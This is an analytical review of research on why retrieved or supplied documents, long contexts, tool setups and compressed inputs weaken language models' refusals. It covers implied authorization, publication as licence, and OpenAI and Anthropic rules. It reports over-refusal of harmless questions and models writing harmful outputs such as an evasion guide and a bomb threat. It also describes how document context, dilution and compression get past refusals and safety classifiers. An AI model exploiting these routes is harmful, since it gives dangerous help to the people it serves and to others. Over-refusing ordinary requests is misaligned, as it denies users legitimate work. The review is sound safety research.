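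The study's headline figures show a larger drop, but they overstate the effect because the test was stricter for requests with documents. Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate fell from 74.2% with the request alone to 13.4% with documents averaging about 5,400 words. Lu and colleagues ran the long version twice, with the request before the document in one run and after it in the other, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were, while the short version had to pass only once.

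Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also controlled for length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, which studies agents that save notes from finished tasks and retrieve them later. They let the agents collect notes from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. As the control, they replaced the notes with equally long additions to the system instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks on which the agents behaved unsafely.

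| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains very little here. The control isn't perfect, because the extra text was also in a different part of the prompt, which models may treat differently. The notes described how to complete routine tasks and had no harmful subject. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to this focus on completing tasks. If they are right, a document can weaken refusal by showing how to carry out a task, as well as by sharing the request's topic.

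At much greater lengths, refusal becomes erratic. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of padding to harmful agent tasks. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

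It is unclear whether either change has to do with safety. With the same padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved and Grok's dropped to zero, so the models were losing the ability to do the tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. These inputs are also far longer than the few passages that changed refusals in the RAG experiments.

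Long context may also reduce refusals by making harmful text a smaller share of the input. *LongGuard* (2026) tested this effect on classifiers that developers use to screen text. As harmless filler increased the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the classifiers' detection of unsafe text fell from 76% to 25%. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, detection fell only from about 85% to 68%, so dilution mattered more than length. *LongGuard* didn't test refusal, which dilution may affect less because a model usually sees the request set apart from the documents. Still, a filter that checks a long document in one pass could miss a harmful paragraph.

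Models can still respond safely to a harmful request in a long context when the request is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model behaved safely every time the long text stated the harmful request outright. They were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. The extra safety training also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

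Conversations are harder to interpret because their content changes as they grow. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models gave fewer safe replies later in the conversation, even as the simulated user's messages became safer. One model's share of safe replies fell to 15%. But earlier harmful requests and partly compliant answers were still in the context, and a model may have been continuing to comply with those requests. The paper therefore doesn't treat accumulated context as the only cause.

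### Harmful text beside a harmless question

Someone asking an ordinary chemistry question may get search results that include instructions for making a bomb. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem built RAGRefuse to test such cases. They combined harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some harmful, in six areas including medicine, law and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

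Sets of harmless passages had little effect on Llama's refusal rate, but one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled it. Going from three passages to seven increased refusals by roughly 20–25%. Llama refused most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

Some of these refusals may again mean only that the documents didn't contain the answer. The prompt restricted the model to the supplied passages, and the refusal count included replies that the question couldn't be answered. If every passage was about something harmful, that reply might have been accurate. This explanation is weaker for the sets with a single harmful passage, because they still contained harmless material on the subject.

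Maskey and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to its being a reasoning model, but Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model. It may refuse less in general.

Documents can therefore move refusal in either direction, even in the same model. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 41.3% of harmful questions when it was given the answer, and in a different test it refused more than half of the harmless questions, mostly when harmful passages came with them. Nawal and colleagues found that pages that enabled the harmful act produced the most harmful answers in their study. This conflicts with one possible explanation of the Llama results, that the model judges the harmfulness of the whole input. If it did, harmless text would make a harmful request look milder and harmful text would make a harmless one look worse, which would reduce discriminability by bringing the two clusters of requests closer together.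 But harmful text beside a harmful request should then produce the most refusals.

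## Do models read a supplied document as permission?

If a company gives a new help-desk employee manuals and asks for answers from them, the employee will reasonably assume that questions about the manuals are part of the job. According to the implied authorization explanation, a language model similarly infers that answering must be approved, because someone built the system, chose the documents and asked for answers based on them.

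Each step can go wrong. A search formula, not a person, chose the five Wikipedia passages that came with the car-chase request, based on the words they shared with it. Even when an operator does choose the documents, the operator approves at most their subject. A police force that loads its pursuit manual into an assistant wants officers to ask about pursuits, but it hasn't approved a guide to escaping them.

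The model often can't tell who supplied the text, either. In OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec*, the "user" role covers what end users type but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". When a developer builds an application on OpenAI's models, the model can't know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. A passage in a user message might therefore come from the operator's database, a search engine or the person asking, so a model that takes it as approval has to guess who gave that approval.

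### What the explanation predicts

If models read a supplied document as permission, the same passage should reduce refusals most when it comes from an operator, who has authority over how the assistant behaves. It should have less effect when it comes from a user, who has less authority, and little effect when the model finds it through its own search, because nobody has approved it.

If models read a supplied document as permission, telling the model that the company had cleared the documents for this purpose should reduce refusals further, and telling it that an automatic search had returned them unreviewed should bring refusals back. Models that write out their reasoning should also sometimes mention the permission.

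The rival explanations don't predict this pattern. A passage is equally public whoever supplies it, and if documents merely disturb refusal, their source shouldn't matter much. A shift in the refusal threshold is less informative, because simply weakening refusal could produce the same shift as permission. A model that believes an operator has approved a subject should refuse fewer requests about it, both harmless and harmful, so c would rise while d′ stayed the same.

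### Same text, different route

Nawal and colleagues came close to testing whether models read a supplied document as permission when they compared pasted web pages with fetched ones. If the models treated pasting as a sign of approval, the pasted pages should have had more effect than the pages fetched by a tool, but they had slightly less.

The difference is small, and describing tools to a model reduces refusals even without documents, which could mask a modest permission effect. The experiment also compared a prompt with a tool, whereas implied authorization predicts the biggest difference between an operator and a user.

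The content of the pages is harder to reconcile with permission. Qwen2.5-14B wrote a bomb threat when it had a fire warden's page on evacuation, although giving an assistant that page doesn't imply approval of a bomb threat. Pages that argued against the harmful act also made answers more harmful, although a sensible reader would take them as a sign that the supplier disapproved. Unrelated pages had no such effect, which does fit implied authorization, since supplying a page about something else doesn't imply approval of the request. If these models infer permission, they do so crudely, treating a subject as allowed because a page covers it, whatever the page says about it. Any explanation based on topic would fit those results equally well.

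An and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the instruction allowed models to use their own knowledge alongside the documents. This is a weak test of implied authorization because both versions of the instruction are worded as if the model will answer, and neither grants or withholds approval.

Zhao and colleagues provide a better counterexample in their study of agents that retrieved their own notes on harmless tasks. The agents behaved unsafely more often with the notes, although no operator or user had chosen them. Even if an agent treats its record of past work as evidence of what it is allowed to do, this record contained only harmless work. Text can evidently weaken refusal when nobody could have approved anything, so implied authorization can't be the whole explanation.

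### Permission from the set-up

Implied authorization seems more plausible when an operator has configured the model for a task. Giving a model a tool for some purpose comes much closer to approving that purpose than giving it an encyclopedia does. This could be partly why tool descriptions alone reduced refusals in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues.

The surrounding instruction mattered there too, since refusals partly recovered when the researchers removed an order to call a tool. Implied authorization predicts this effect, but a model might also obey such an order because it was trained to, without inferring whether the operator approves of the task.

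Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude, as in their title, that system prompts (the standing instructions an operator writes) affect response bias more than discriminability. This fits a model that decides how strict to be based on the operator's instructions, but it doesn't show that the model does the same with documents.

In the chemistry experiments by Lee and colleagues, the DrugAgent harness made GPT-5.2 far more willing to help make compounds more harmful, but STELLA and CACTUS had almost no effect. These results count against the idea that a professional setting is enough to imply approval, because all five harnesses tested provided a scientific setting. Something particular to each harness must matter, such as the wording of its instructions or the way it splits up the work.

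### Reasoning traces

Some models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which seems the obvious place to look for signs that they have inferred permission. For example, a model might write that the user evidently works in security, or that the documents suggest an approved project.

But the effect also occurs without such a trace. Wikipedia passages made Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o less safe, although these models answer without writing one. If they inferred permission, they didn't state it.

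A trace that mentions a legitimate purpose is also hard to interpret. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request has both acceptable and unacceptable readings, so a model may assume an innocent purpose even without a document. A rise in such assumptions once a document is present would count as evidence that the model reads it as permission, as would a trace that cites the document as the reason. Even then, the sentence about permission might only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence, letting the model continue from the edited trace and checking whether it now refuses.

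That is practical with open models. OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of its own reasoning models' traces. Its reasons include competition and the possibility that a trace contains reasoning about answers that would break OpenAI's rules. Outsiders therefore mostly have to judge from those models' behavior whether they infer permission.

### What OpenAI has taught its models about supplied text

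Models might also treat documents as permission because their developers trained them to. The first draft of the *Model Spec*, from May 2024, came close to requiring this. It told the model never to refuse to transform or analyse content the user supplied, and to assume the user had the rights to it.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the draft Spec as guidelines, based partly on documentation already in use, for the researchers and trainers who shape the company's models with human feedback. A trainer who followed the draft would mark down a model for refusing to translate a threatening letter that a user had pasted in. After enough such examples, a model could learn that harmful text in the context makes an otherwise unacceptable answer acceptable.

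Under the draft, however, the model was supposed to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool results as information, not as instructions to follow. The AI commentator Mowshowitz praised this rule in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. So from the beginning, the presence of a supplied text could justify an answer, even though the model was not supposed to follow instructions in it.

In February 2025, OpenAI divided disallowed content into categories. It intended the new section on limits to cover every reason for a model to refuse (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the only "prohibited" content is sexual content involving minors, which the model must not produce even by transforming a user's text. "Restricted" content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data, which the model may transform when the user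 supplies it.

OpenAI's October 2025 version is more precise. It lets the model translate, summarise or classify restricted text, or correct its grammar, as long as the user put the text itself in the conversation. The model may draw only on that text. It must not fill in missing parts of disallowed content, fix errors in instructions for something dangerous, or use a link or title from the user to fetch such content.

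The table gives some of the cases that OpenAI uses to illustrate its rules on supplied text, privacy and copyright.

| Request | Where the content or permission comes from | Response OpenAI wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List names, class years and phone numbers | An alumni directory that the user uploads | Make the list |
| Translate a question about where to get cannabis | The user's message | Translate it |
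| Collect a company's employees' home addresses and Social Security numbers | Anything the model can find, including leaks | Decline those details and suggest another way to make contact |
| Give a mayor's personal phone number | The web | Decline, but offer the office number |
| Print a whole book | A developer's instruction that the model may do so | Decline and offer a summary |

OpenAI wants a model's handling of personal data to depend on how the model gets it. The model has more latitude with a phone number in an uploaded file than with one it would have to look up. But when Nawal and colleagues tested open models with harmful requests, fetched pages had at least as much effect as pasted ones.

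OpenAI justifies the exception mainly by arguing that transforming a text users already have adds little risk, and that other tools can translate or check spelling anyway. That reasoning has little to do with permission. The assumption about rights is closer to implied authorization, because OpenAI has the model treat users as entitled to share a text simply because they supplied it. But the right to share a document, which OpenAI's terms of use require users to have, isn't approval for a dangerous use of it. OpenAI leaves misuse largely to monitoring and blocking outside the model, because the model often lacks the context to identify it.

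The car-chase guide falls well outside this exception because a search supplied the passages, most of the guide came from the model's own knowledge, and writing a new guide isn't a transformation. A model that complied wasn't applying OpenAI's rule correctly.

The model could still have learned the wrong lesson from a similar rule. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. A model trained to translate pasted threats may have learned the narrow exception, or it may have learned that harmful text in the context makes any request more acceptable. Both lessons would earn the same ratings for translations and would lead to different behavior only when a request goes beyond the supplied text.

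Nobody has shown that this happened, and OpenAI's rule can't be the main cause, because the effect appears in models from many companies. Supplied passages affected Meta's Llama-3-8B about as much as they affected GPT-4o. Meta may have taught its models something similar, since summarising and translating awkward material is an ordinary request, but the Model Spec isn't evidence of that.

### When permission is supposed to count

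OpenAI lets models act on implied permission in small matters. Its rules have levels of authority, and context alone can override the lowest level, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Overriding some other defaults requires an explicit instruction.

The rule against detailed instructions for dangerous activities is at the highest level, "root", which nobody in the conversation can override. OpenAI gives the example of a system message, which only OpenAI can send, that announces a "safety testing mode" and instructs the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse a request for sexual content involving a minor. If an explicit system message can't override a root rule, an operator's presumed approval shouldn't either. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-level content influence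 how it interprets higher-level principles, and supplied documents rank lowest, with no authority by default.

A model that answers a dangerous question because a document seems to permit it is therefore treating a root rule as a guideline. This is a mistake under OpenAI's published rules, but those rules are little evidence of how often models make it, because OpenAI describes the Spec as a target and its training can lag behind.

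### Context in the current rules

OpenAI published the current Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that it now wants models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German guide to the revision for IT teams, Cornelißen (2026) mentions no change to the exception for transforming supplied text, which is weak evidence that the exception survives.

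The most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec is a section called "Consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers how conversations, memories and other "contextual evidence" should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Files and tool results also count as context. OpenAI is thus asking models to infer what people want from the material around a request, and implied authorization starts from the same kind of inference.

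It also limits what a model may do with the inference. Cornelißen quotes a sentence saying that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. When a case is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

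OpenAI seems to have had personalisation in mind, and another of its examples is a draft email that must not reveal a user's pregnancy to her colleagues. The same limits make sense for a search database. The model is only inferring that the operator probably approves, and a safety rule outranks even the operator's explicit instructions.

Anthropic leaves more to judgment. *Claude's Constitution* likewise treats instructions in documents and search results as information. But it also asks Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. When weighing a request, Claude should consider the plausible reasons behind it and how much its help adds to what is freely available.

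A model trained this way has practice in assuming unstated good reasons, and implied authorization depends on that habit. But the presumption applies to an operator's instructions, and a retrieved passage isn't an instruction. To extend the presumption to the passage, the model would have to treat the passage's presence as something the operator had asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model in An and colleagues' experiment, but it predates the 2026 constitution, so that result isn't evidence for or against the current text.

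### Authority and evidence

A document can have no authority and still be good evidence of what someone is trying to do. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry question, but should refuse if the user says they want to build the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy. The model may describe common shoplifting methods to someone who says they run a small shop, provided the answer stays general. A document can provide the same kind of evidence as these remarks. For example, a pasted staff manual on preventing theft makes the shopkeeper's story more believable without instructing the model to do anything.

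Models are not supposed to give detailed instructions for a weapon even when the context suggests a good purpose, because OpenAI allows no exception for informational or historical purposes or for a "good cause". Signs of a harmful purpose, however, can turn an otherwise acceptable request into one the model should refuse. Evidence about purpose matters most for the many requests that have both innocent and harmful uses. The 2025 rules also told models never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so models have to judge from the context.

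How much a document should change that judgment depends on who would be likely to supply it. Let L stand for a legitimate user, M for a malicious one, q for the question and D for the document. By Bayes' rule,

odds of L to M after seeing D = odds given q alone × P(D | L, q) / P(D | M, q)

Suppose 10% of the people who ask a certain question are malicious, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a legitimate user. If 30% of legitimate users and 10% of malicious ones would paste in a staff manual, the presence of a manual triples the odds to 27 to 1, and the chance that the user is malicious falls to about 3.6%. The manual stops being evidence of legitimacy once malicious users learn that pasting one in helps, because they will all do it.

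With retrieval, the ratio is 1 from the start. A search formula such as BM25 returns the same passages for the same question whoever asks it, so the passages provide no information about the user beyond what the question provides. The operator's choice of collection can be informative. A hospital that connects its prescribing guidelines probably has clinicians among its users, and a model could take that into account even if the search returned nothing. English Wikipedia, which An and colleagues used, suits almost any product and user, so an operator's choice of it is little evidence about who is asking.

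## Do models treat earlier publication as a licence to repeat?

A passage shows that someone has already written about the subject, even if it reveals nothing about the user. According to the "publication as licence" explanation, models answer more readily for that reason. The argument is that the user already has the text or could find it, so anyone who wanted to misuse it could do so without the model. Repeating it would therefore add no harm, and refusing would only get in the way of people with good reasons to ask.

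Developers give earlier publication some weight. Anthropic wants Claude to consider how much its help adds to what is freely available, and gives the example of a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most of 1,000 people asking this would probably be curious or concerned about safety, and the answer is easy to find online, so Claude can explain what not to mix. Claude should hesitate over a request for step-by-step instructions for making such gases, even if the user could get them elsewhere. It should also consider how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect.

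OpenAI gives more weight to whether the user already has the material than to whether it has been published. Its exception for transforming text covers only what the user has pasted in, and models must withhold private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". The difference matters when a model can search, because it may retrieve a published passage that the user didn't already have and might never have found alone.

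### The evidence from published pages

If a model treats earlier publication as a licence to repeat, it should comply more often when the document contains the answer, because the answer is then already public. Its answers should stay close to the document, because publication would justify repeating only what was published. The same passage should also have more effect if it comes from a respected publication than from someone's private notes. This last prediction is the most useful, because the rival explanations give little reason to expect it. The first two are less useful because a document containing the answer would lead to more harmful answers anyway by supplying missing information, and a model told to answer from a document will usually stay close to it.

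In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, models gave the most harmful answers when the document contained the answer. But the car-chase guide and the bomb threat both went well beyond the supplied documents. A published guide to evacuating a building doesn't make a bomb threat public, so earlier publication is no reason for a model to write one.

Publication also can't explain two other results. Nawal and colleagues found an effect from relevant web pages but not from unrelated ones, which were just as public. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe after retrieving their own unpublished notes.

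A looser version of the explanation fits the web-page results better. The model might treat an encyclopedia article as evidence that people discuss the subject openly, so one more account would do little harm. But Llama-3-8B had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia, and it still refused the car-chase request until the passages were in its context. Models also learn mostly from published text, so a model that applied this argument consistently would refuse very little. For the explanation to hold, the passages would have to serve as a reminder that the subject is public.

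### Harmful text in harmless tasks

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models repeat harmful text that the user supplies. They paired each of 1,357 harmful passages, on subjects including hate, self-harm and graphic violence, with each of nine otherwise harmless tasks, and gave every pair to nine models. They used OpenAI's moderation classifier to judge whether each output was harmful. The classifier agreed with human annotators on about 81% of a sample.

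The table shows the share of passages that led to harmful output in each task, averaged across the models. The groundedness score, from 1 to 5, measures how closely the harmful outputs matched the supplied passage.

| Task | Harmful output (% of passages) | Groundedness of harmful output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translate the passage | 51.2 | 4.94 |
| Summarise it | 40.0 | 4.96 |
| Explain it | 35.2 | 4.94 |
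| Write a story based on it | 32.5 | 4.75 |
| Polish it | 31.9 | 4.94 |
| Extend it | 26.8 | 4.84 |
| Disseminate it | 14.5 | 4.65 |
| Write in its style | 9.5 | 3.02 |
| Write posts on its topic | 7.1 | 3.19 |

Models reworked harmful text much more readily than they wrote new text like it, as we would expect if they treated earlier publication as a licence to repeat. But differences between the tasks would produce much of this pattern anyway. A translation is the same passage in another language, so its high groundedness doesn't show why the model agreed to write it. A request for new posts about an ethnic group that imitate a hateful passage is also more obviously harmful than a request to translate the passage, so models would probably refuse it more often whether or not they treat publication as a licence.

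The models differed widely. Averaged over the nine tasks, Llama 3 produced harmful output for 4% of passages and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 45%. When translating, Qwen3 produced harmful output for 96% of passages. The newest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 36% and 39%. Both are now about a year old.

Chu and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful passage as harmful. They take this standard from the professional code of human translators, which they say requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. OpenAI allows many of the same translations. The 51% figure therefore measures how often models translated harmful text, but whether each translation was a failure depends on whose standard one applies.

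GPT-5.2 produced harmful output more often than GPT-4 Turbo (36% against 22%), which Chu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models aren't necessarily safer. But GPT-4 Turbo dates from before OpenAI first published a rule on supplied text, so part of the increase may come from GPT-5.2 following that rule. The rule can't explain the whole increase. When the task was to extend the passage, GPT-5.2's rate was 35%, compared with 12% for GPT-4 Turbo, and its harmful output was less closely grounded in the passage (4.14 against 4.94). GPT-5.2 was apparently adding more material, and OpenAI forbids adding harmful material to a user's text.

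None of these results shows that the models treated earlier publication as a reason to repeat harmful material. An uncensored language model wrote the passages, so they had never been published, and the prompts didn't describe them as published or unpublished. The closest test was a side check in which Chu and colleagues compared 184 harmful posts from 4chan, a public message board, with rewritten versions that had never been online. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks with the originals and 3.20 with the rewrites, and the other models' results were similarly close. Earlier publication made almost no difference, but it could only have affected a model that recognised the posts. Giving models the same passage under different labels, as a journal article in one run and private notes in another, would be a fairer test.

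### Excusing the harm or missing it

A model that treats publication as a licence identifies a passage as harmful but treats repeating it as doing no further damage. Alternatively, a model might translate the passage without assessing it at all. Chu and colleagues ran several smaller experiments, mostly on translation, that help to distinguish these two explanations. They used the 94 passages of hate speech and six of the models, and people judged the outputs.

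In one experiment, researchers told the models to check the passage for safety before translating it. The rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and stayed below 5% for the other five models. The models nearly always refused to translate passages they had flagged and translated those they had cleared. If the models had been excusing the harm because the user already had the text, the check should have changed little, since the user still had it. But the instruction may also have changed the task, because a user who asks for a safety check presumably wants the model to stop if the passage fails.

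Diluting the harmful text had the opposite effect. Chu and colleagues built inputs from ten segments and varied how many were hateful. In four models, the rate of harmful translations was 29 to 49 percentage points higher when one segment was hateful than when all ten were. The user has the hateful segment in both cases, so the argument from availability doesn't justify treating them differently. A model that overlooks small amounts of harmful text would behave this way. Variety made the harm easier for GPT-4 Turbo to catch. Its rate was 30 points lower with five different hateful passages than with five copies of one.

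The subject of the passage mattered too. In the main experiment, passages of graphic violence led to harmful output in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, while hateful passages did so in only 0.9. The user already had both kinds of passage and nobody had published either, so possession and publication don't explain the difference. The models probably have stronger training against hate speech than against gore.

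Gaps in training could also explain why translation was the weakest task. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public collection of human preference data, of the kind developers use for safety training, and found nothing resembling a translation request. A model trained on such data would have had little practice judging text it was only asked to translate. The collection is several years old, though, and developers don't publish most of what they train on now.

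One of the smaller experiments gives more support to the idea that models treat earlier publication as a licence to repeat. The researchers asked models to write posts about a fictional character, using the hateful passage alone or the passage together with their own knowledge. Restricting the models to the passage raised the rate of harmful posts by 9 to 32 points in four models, while the two Llama models wrote no harmful posts either way. Chu and colleagues conclude that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from the user, which is what we would expect if models treated the supplied text as already in circulation.

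A simpler explanation is that a model restricted to a hateful passage has little else to write with, while a model that can also use its own knowledge can fill the posts with harmless material. The same restriction hardly affected safety with An and colleagues' mostly harmless passages. That result fits the simpler explanation better, because a general tendency to trust supplied text should have affected safety there too.

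### Where the argument fails

Even if models don't reason this way now, a developer might want them to, because the argument is sometimes right. A model that corrects the spelling in a user's own document gives the user almost nothing new, however unpleasant the document is. The argument weakens as the model contributes more.

The argument that material is already public fails most plainly when the model adds its own knowledge, because the addition isn't in the published passage. Even a small addition can matter a lot if it fixes a mistake that would have stopped the user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models outperformed a control group on computer-based biology tasks that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Of the novices with access, 93.5% reported using the models for research, and 80.5% got direct answers to key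 questions. Only 12% rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, but the researchers' analysis suggests that correcting errors may explain the improvement better than explanations or information gathering do. If that is right, a novice who already has all the relevant papers still gains from a model that spots what went wrong.

The argument also fails when the model finds something the user would not have found. "Publicly available" covers both the first result of an obvious search and an appendix to a technical report in a foreign language. A search agent that writes good queries and reads everything they return can make the appendix as accessible as the first result. Anthropic tells Claude to think of its responses as policies, because many people with different aims send the same message. On that view, the fact that a determined person could find a text doesn't justify repeating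 it, because some of the people asking would have given up without the model's help.

Assembling scattered information can create something that nobody has published. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks for personal details of a company's employees. The response it marks as wrong is a plan to collect names from professional networking sites, guess email addresses and test which ones work, and look up home addresses on a city property map. Much of this information is public, but the finished list would be new and far more useful to a stalker than the separate records. Courts have faced the same problem with compiled public information.

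A model that checks only whether each piece of information is public would approve every piece and miss the harm they could do together. Current models do miss this kind of harm. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, 15 models responded safely to explicit harmful requests at least 95% of the time on average, even in long texts. When the models had to piece the same requests together, the average fell to 52–60% in short contexts and 40–45% in the longest.

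The models could put the pieces together. One reconstructed harmless aims correctly almost every time, yet often went along with harmful aims built in the same way. Giving another model more time to reason raised its safe responses from 27% to 80%. In a sample of reasoning traces, most unsafe answers produced with little reasoning came from a failure to recognise the combined aim as harmful. That again looks more like overlooking harm than excusing it, although the pieces were written for the test and weren't real publications.

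A user can also have a text but be unable to use it. Someone with a manual in a language they can't read gains a lot from a translation, and a beginner may gain even more from a clear explanation of a specialist paper. OpenAI's point about other tools is reasonable for translation, which is cheap and widely available. It is a weaker defence of explanation, because a good model may explain a text much better than anything else available to the user.

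The argument also holds only if the user is the only person who matters. Some texts do harm by reaching people who don't already have them. Chu and colleagues give the example of an English text on ways to bully people, which a French translation could bring to French-speaking communities. They also cite a man whom a US court convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, partly for translating extremist books and videos into English for a website, which gave material already in circulation a new audience.

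How a model presents propaganda can matter more than whether the words are already public. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a line of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote an antisemitic line from a 1930s leaflet if it identifies the source and explains how the language dehumanises people, but it may not reproduce the line with only a note that the slogan was common at the time.

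## Is refusal simply weaker when documents are present?

Some of the evidence fits neither the permission nor the publication explanation, such as the finding that some agents became less safe after retrieving their own notes. The plain weakening explanation is that documents disturb the model's trained habit of refusing without leading it to conclude anything. Several ordinary features of training and prompting could cause this.

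### Training on short requests

Developers have mostly taught refusal with short, standalone requests. In a RAG system, most of the input looks unlike those examples. A model could understand the request and still fail to refuse it because the input is unfamiliar.

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) gives a clear example of this. The paper studies context compression, which reduces computation by turning text into a short list of vectors that the model reads in place of the words. Researchers train the compressor to keep enough information to reconstruct the text, but they don't train it on safety data. Nguyen and Lin compressed whole requests with two methods, ICAE and ARC. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

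| Model | Method | Plain text | Compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2 | 36.5 |

The models could still refuse. With ICAE, Nguyen and Lin brought refusals back to nearly their original rate by adding a signal to the vectors, without retraining the model. They derived the signal from how the vectors changed when a request came with a remark that it violated safety guidelines. They chose where to add the signal using a simple classifier that took only the vectors as input, so at least some information about harm had survived compression.

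This shows that refusal can fail when the model understands a request, but not that the same happens with documents, because in RAG the request is still in ordinary words and only the surrounding text is unfamiliar.

Putting a harmful request in an unfamiliar context doesn't usually weaken refusal much by itself. In the control condition of *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the harmful request appeared word for word inside up to 64,000 tokens of text. At that length, 14 of the 15 models responded safely at least 91% of the time, although Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 55%. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest score on a five-point scale. Still, most of these models had learned to refuse in contexts far longer than five Wikipedia passages.

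### Instructions that pull towards answering

Prompts that supply documents usually also instruct the model to use them. The template in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* includes the instruction "use only the information given in the contexts to answer the question". The template doesn't mention declining, so it may make the model more likely to follow instructions and less likely to refuse.

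Rodríguez and colleagues found that a direct order can greatly reduce refusals. Tool descriptions alone had already reduced them, and adding an order to carry out the action reduced them further, from 73.0% to 29.5% in Qwen3-32B and from 39.5% to 9.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate hardly changed, from 82.6% to 79.4%. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had no consistent effect, so general encouragement to act wasn't enough. The order also changed the form of the reply from conversation to a tool call, which may account for some of the drop.

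Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the effect of instructions more systematically. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three wordings at each of three levels of detail. They gave 13 models the same requests under different prompts and calculated the threshold, c, and discriminability, d′.

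The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a measure that one factor accounts for after excluding variation from the other factors.

| Models and requests | Prompt family, effect on c | Prompt family, effect on d′ | Level of detail, effect on c | Level of detail, effect on d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.014 |
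| Ten open models, 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.215 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

Instructions changed the models' threshold for refusing much more reliably than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence is weaker for frontier models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all the models shared were harmful, so refusing one more of them changes a model's hit rate by more than ten points.

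The raw differences in c and d′ are closer in size than their effect sizes are. On average, the threshold, c, was 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations. The gap in d′ between the evidence prompts (2.25) and the answering prompts (2.46) was almost as large. But c shifted in the same direction between refusing and answering prompts for all 13 models, while the differences in d′ varied from model to model.

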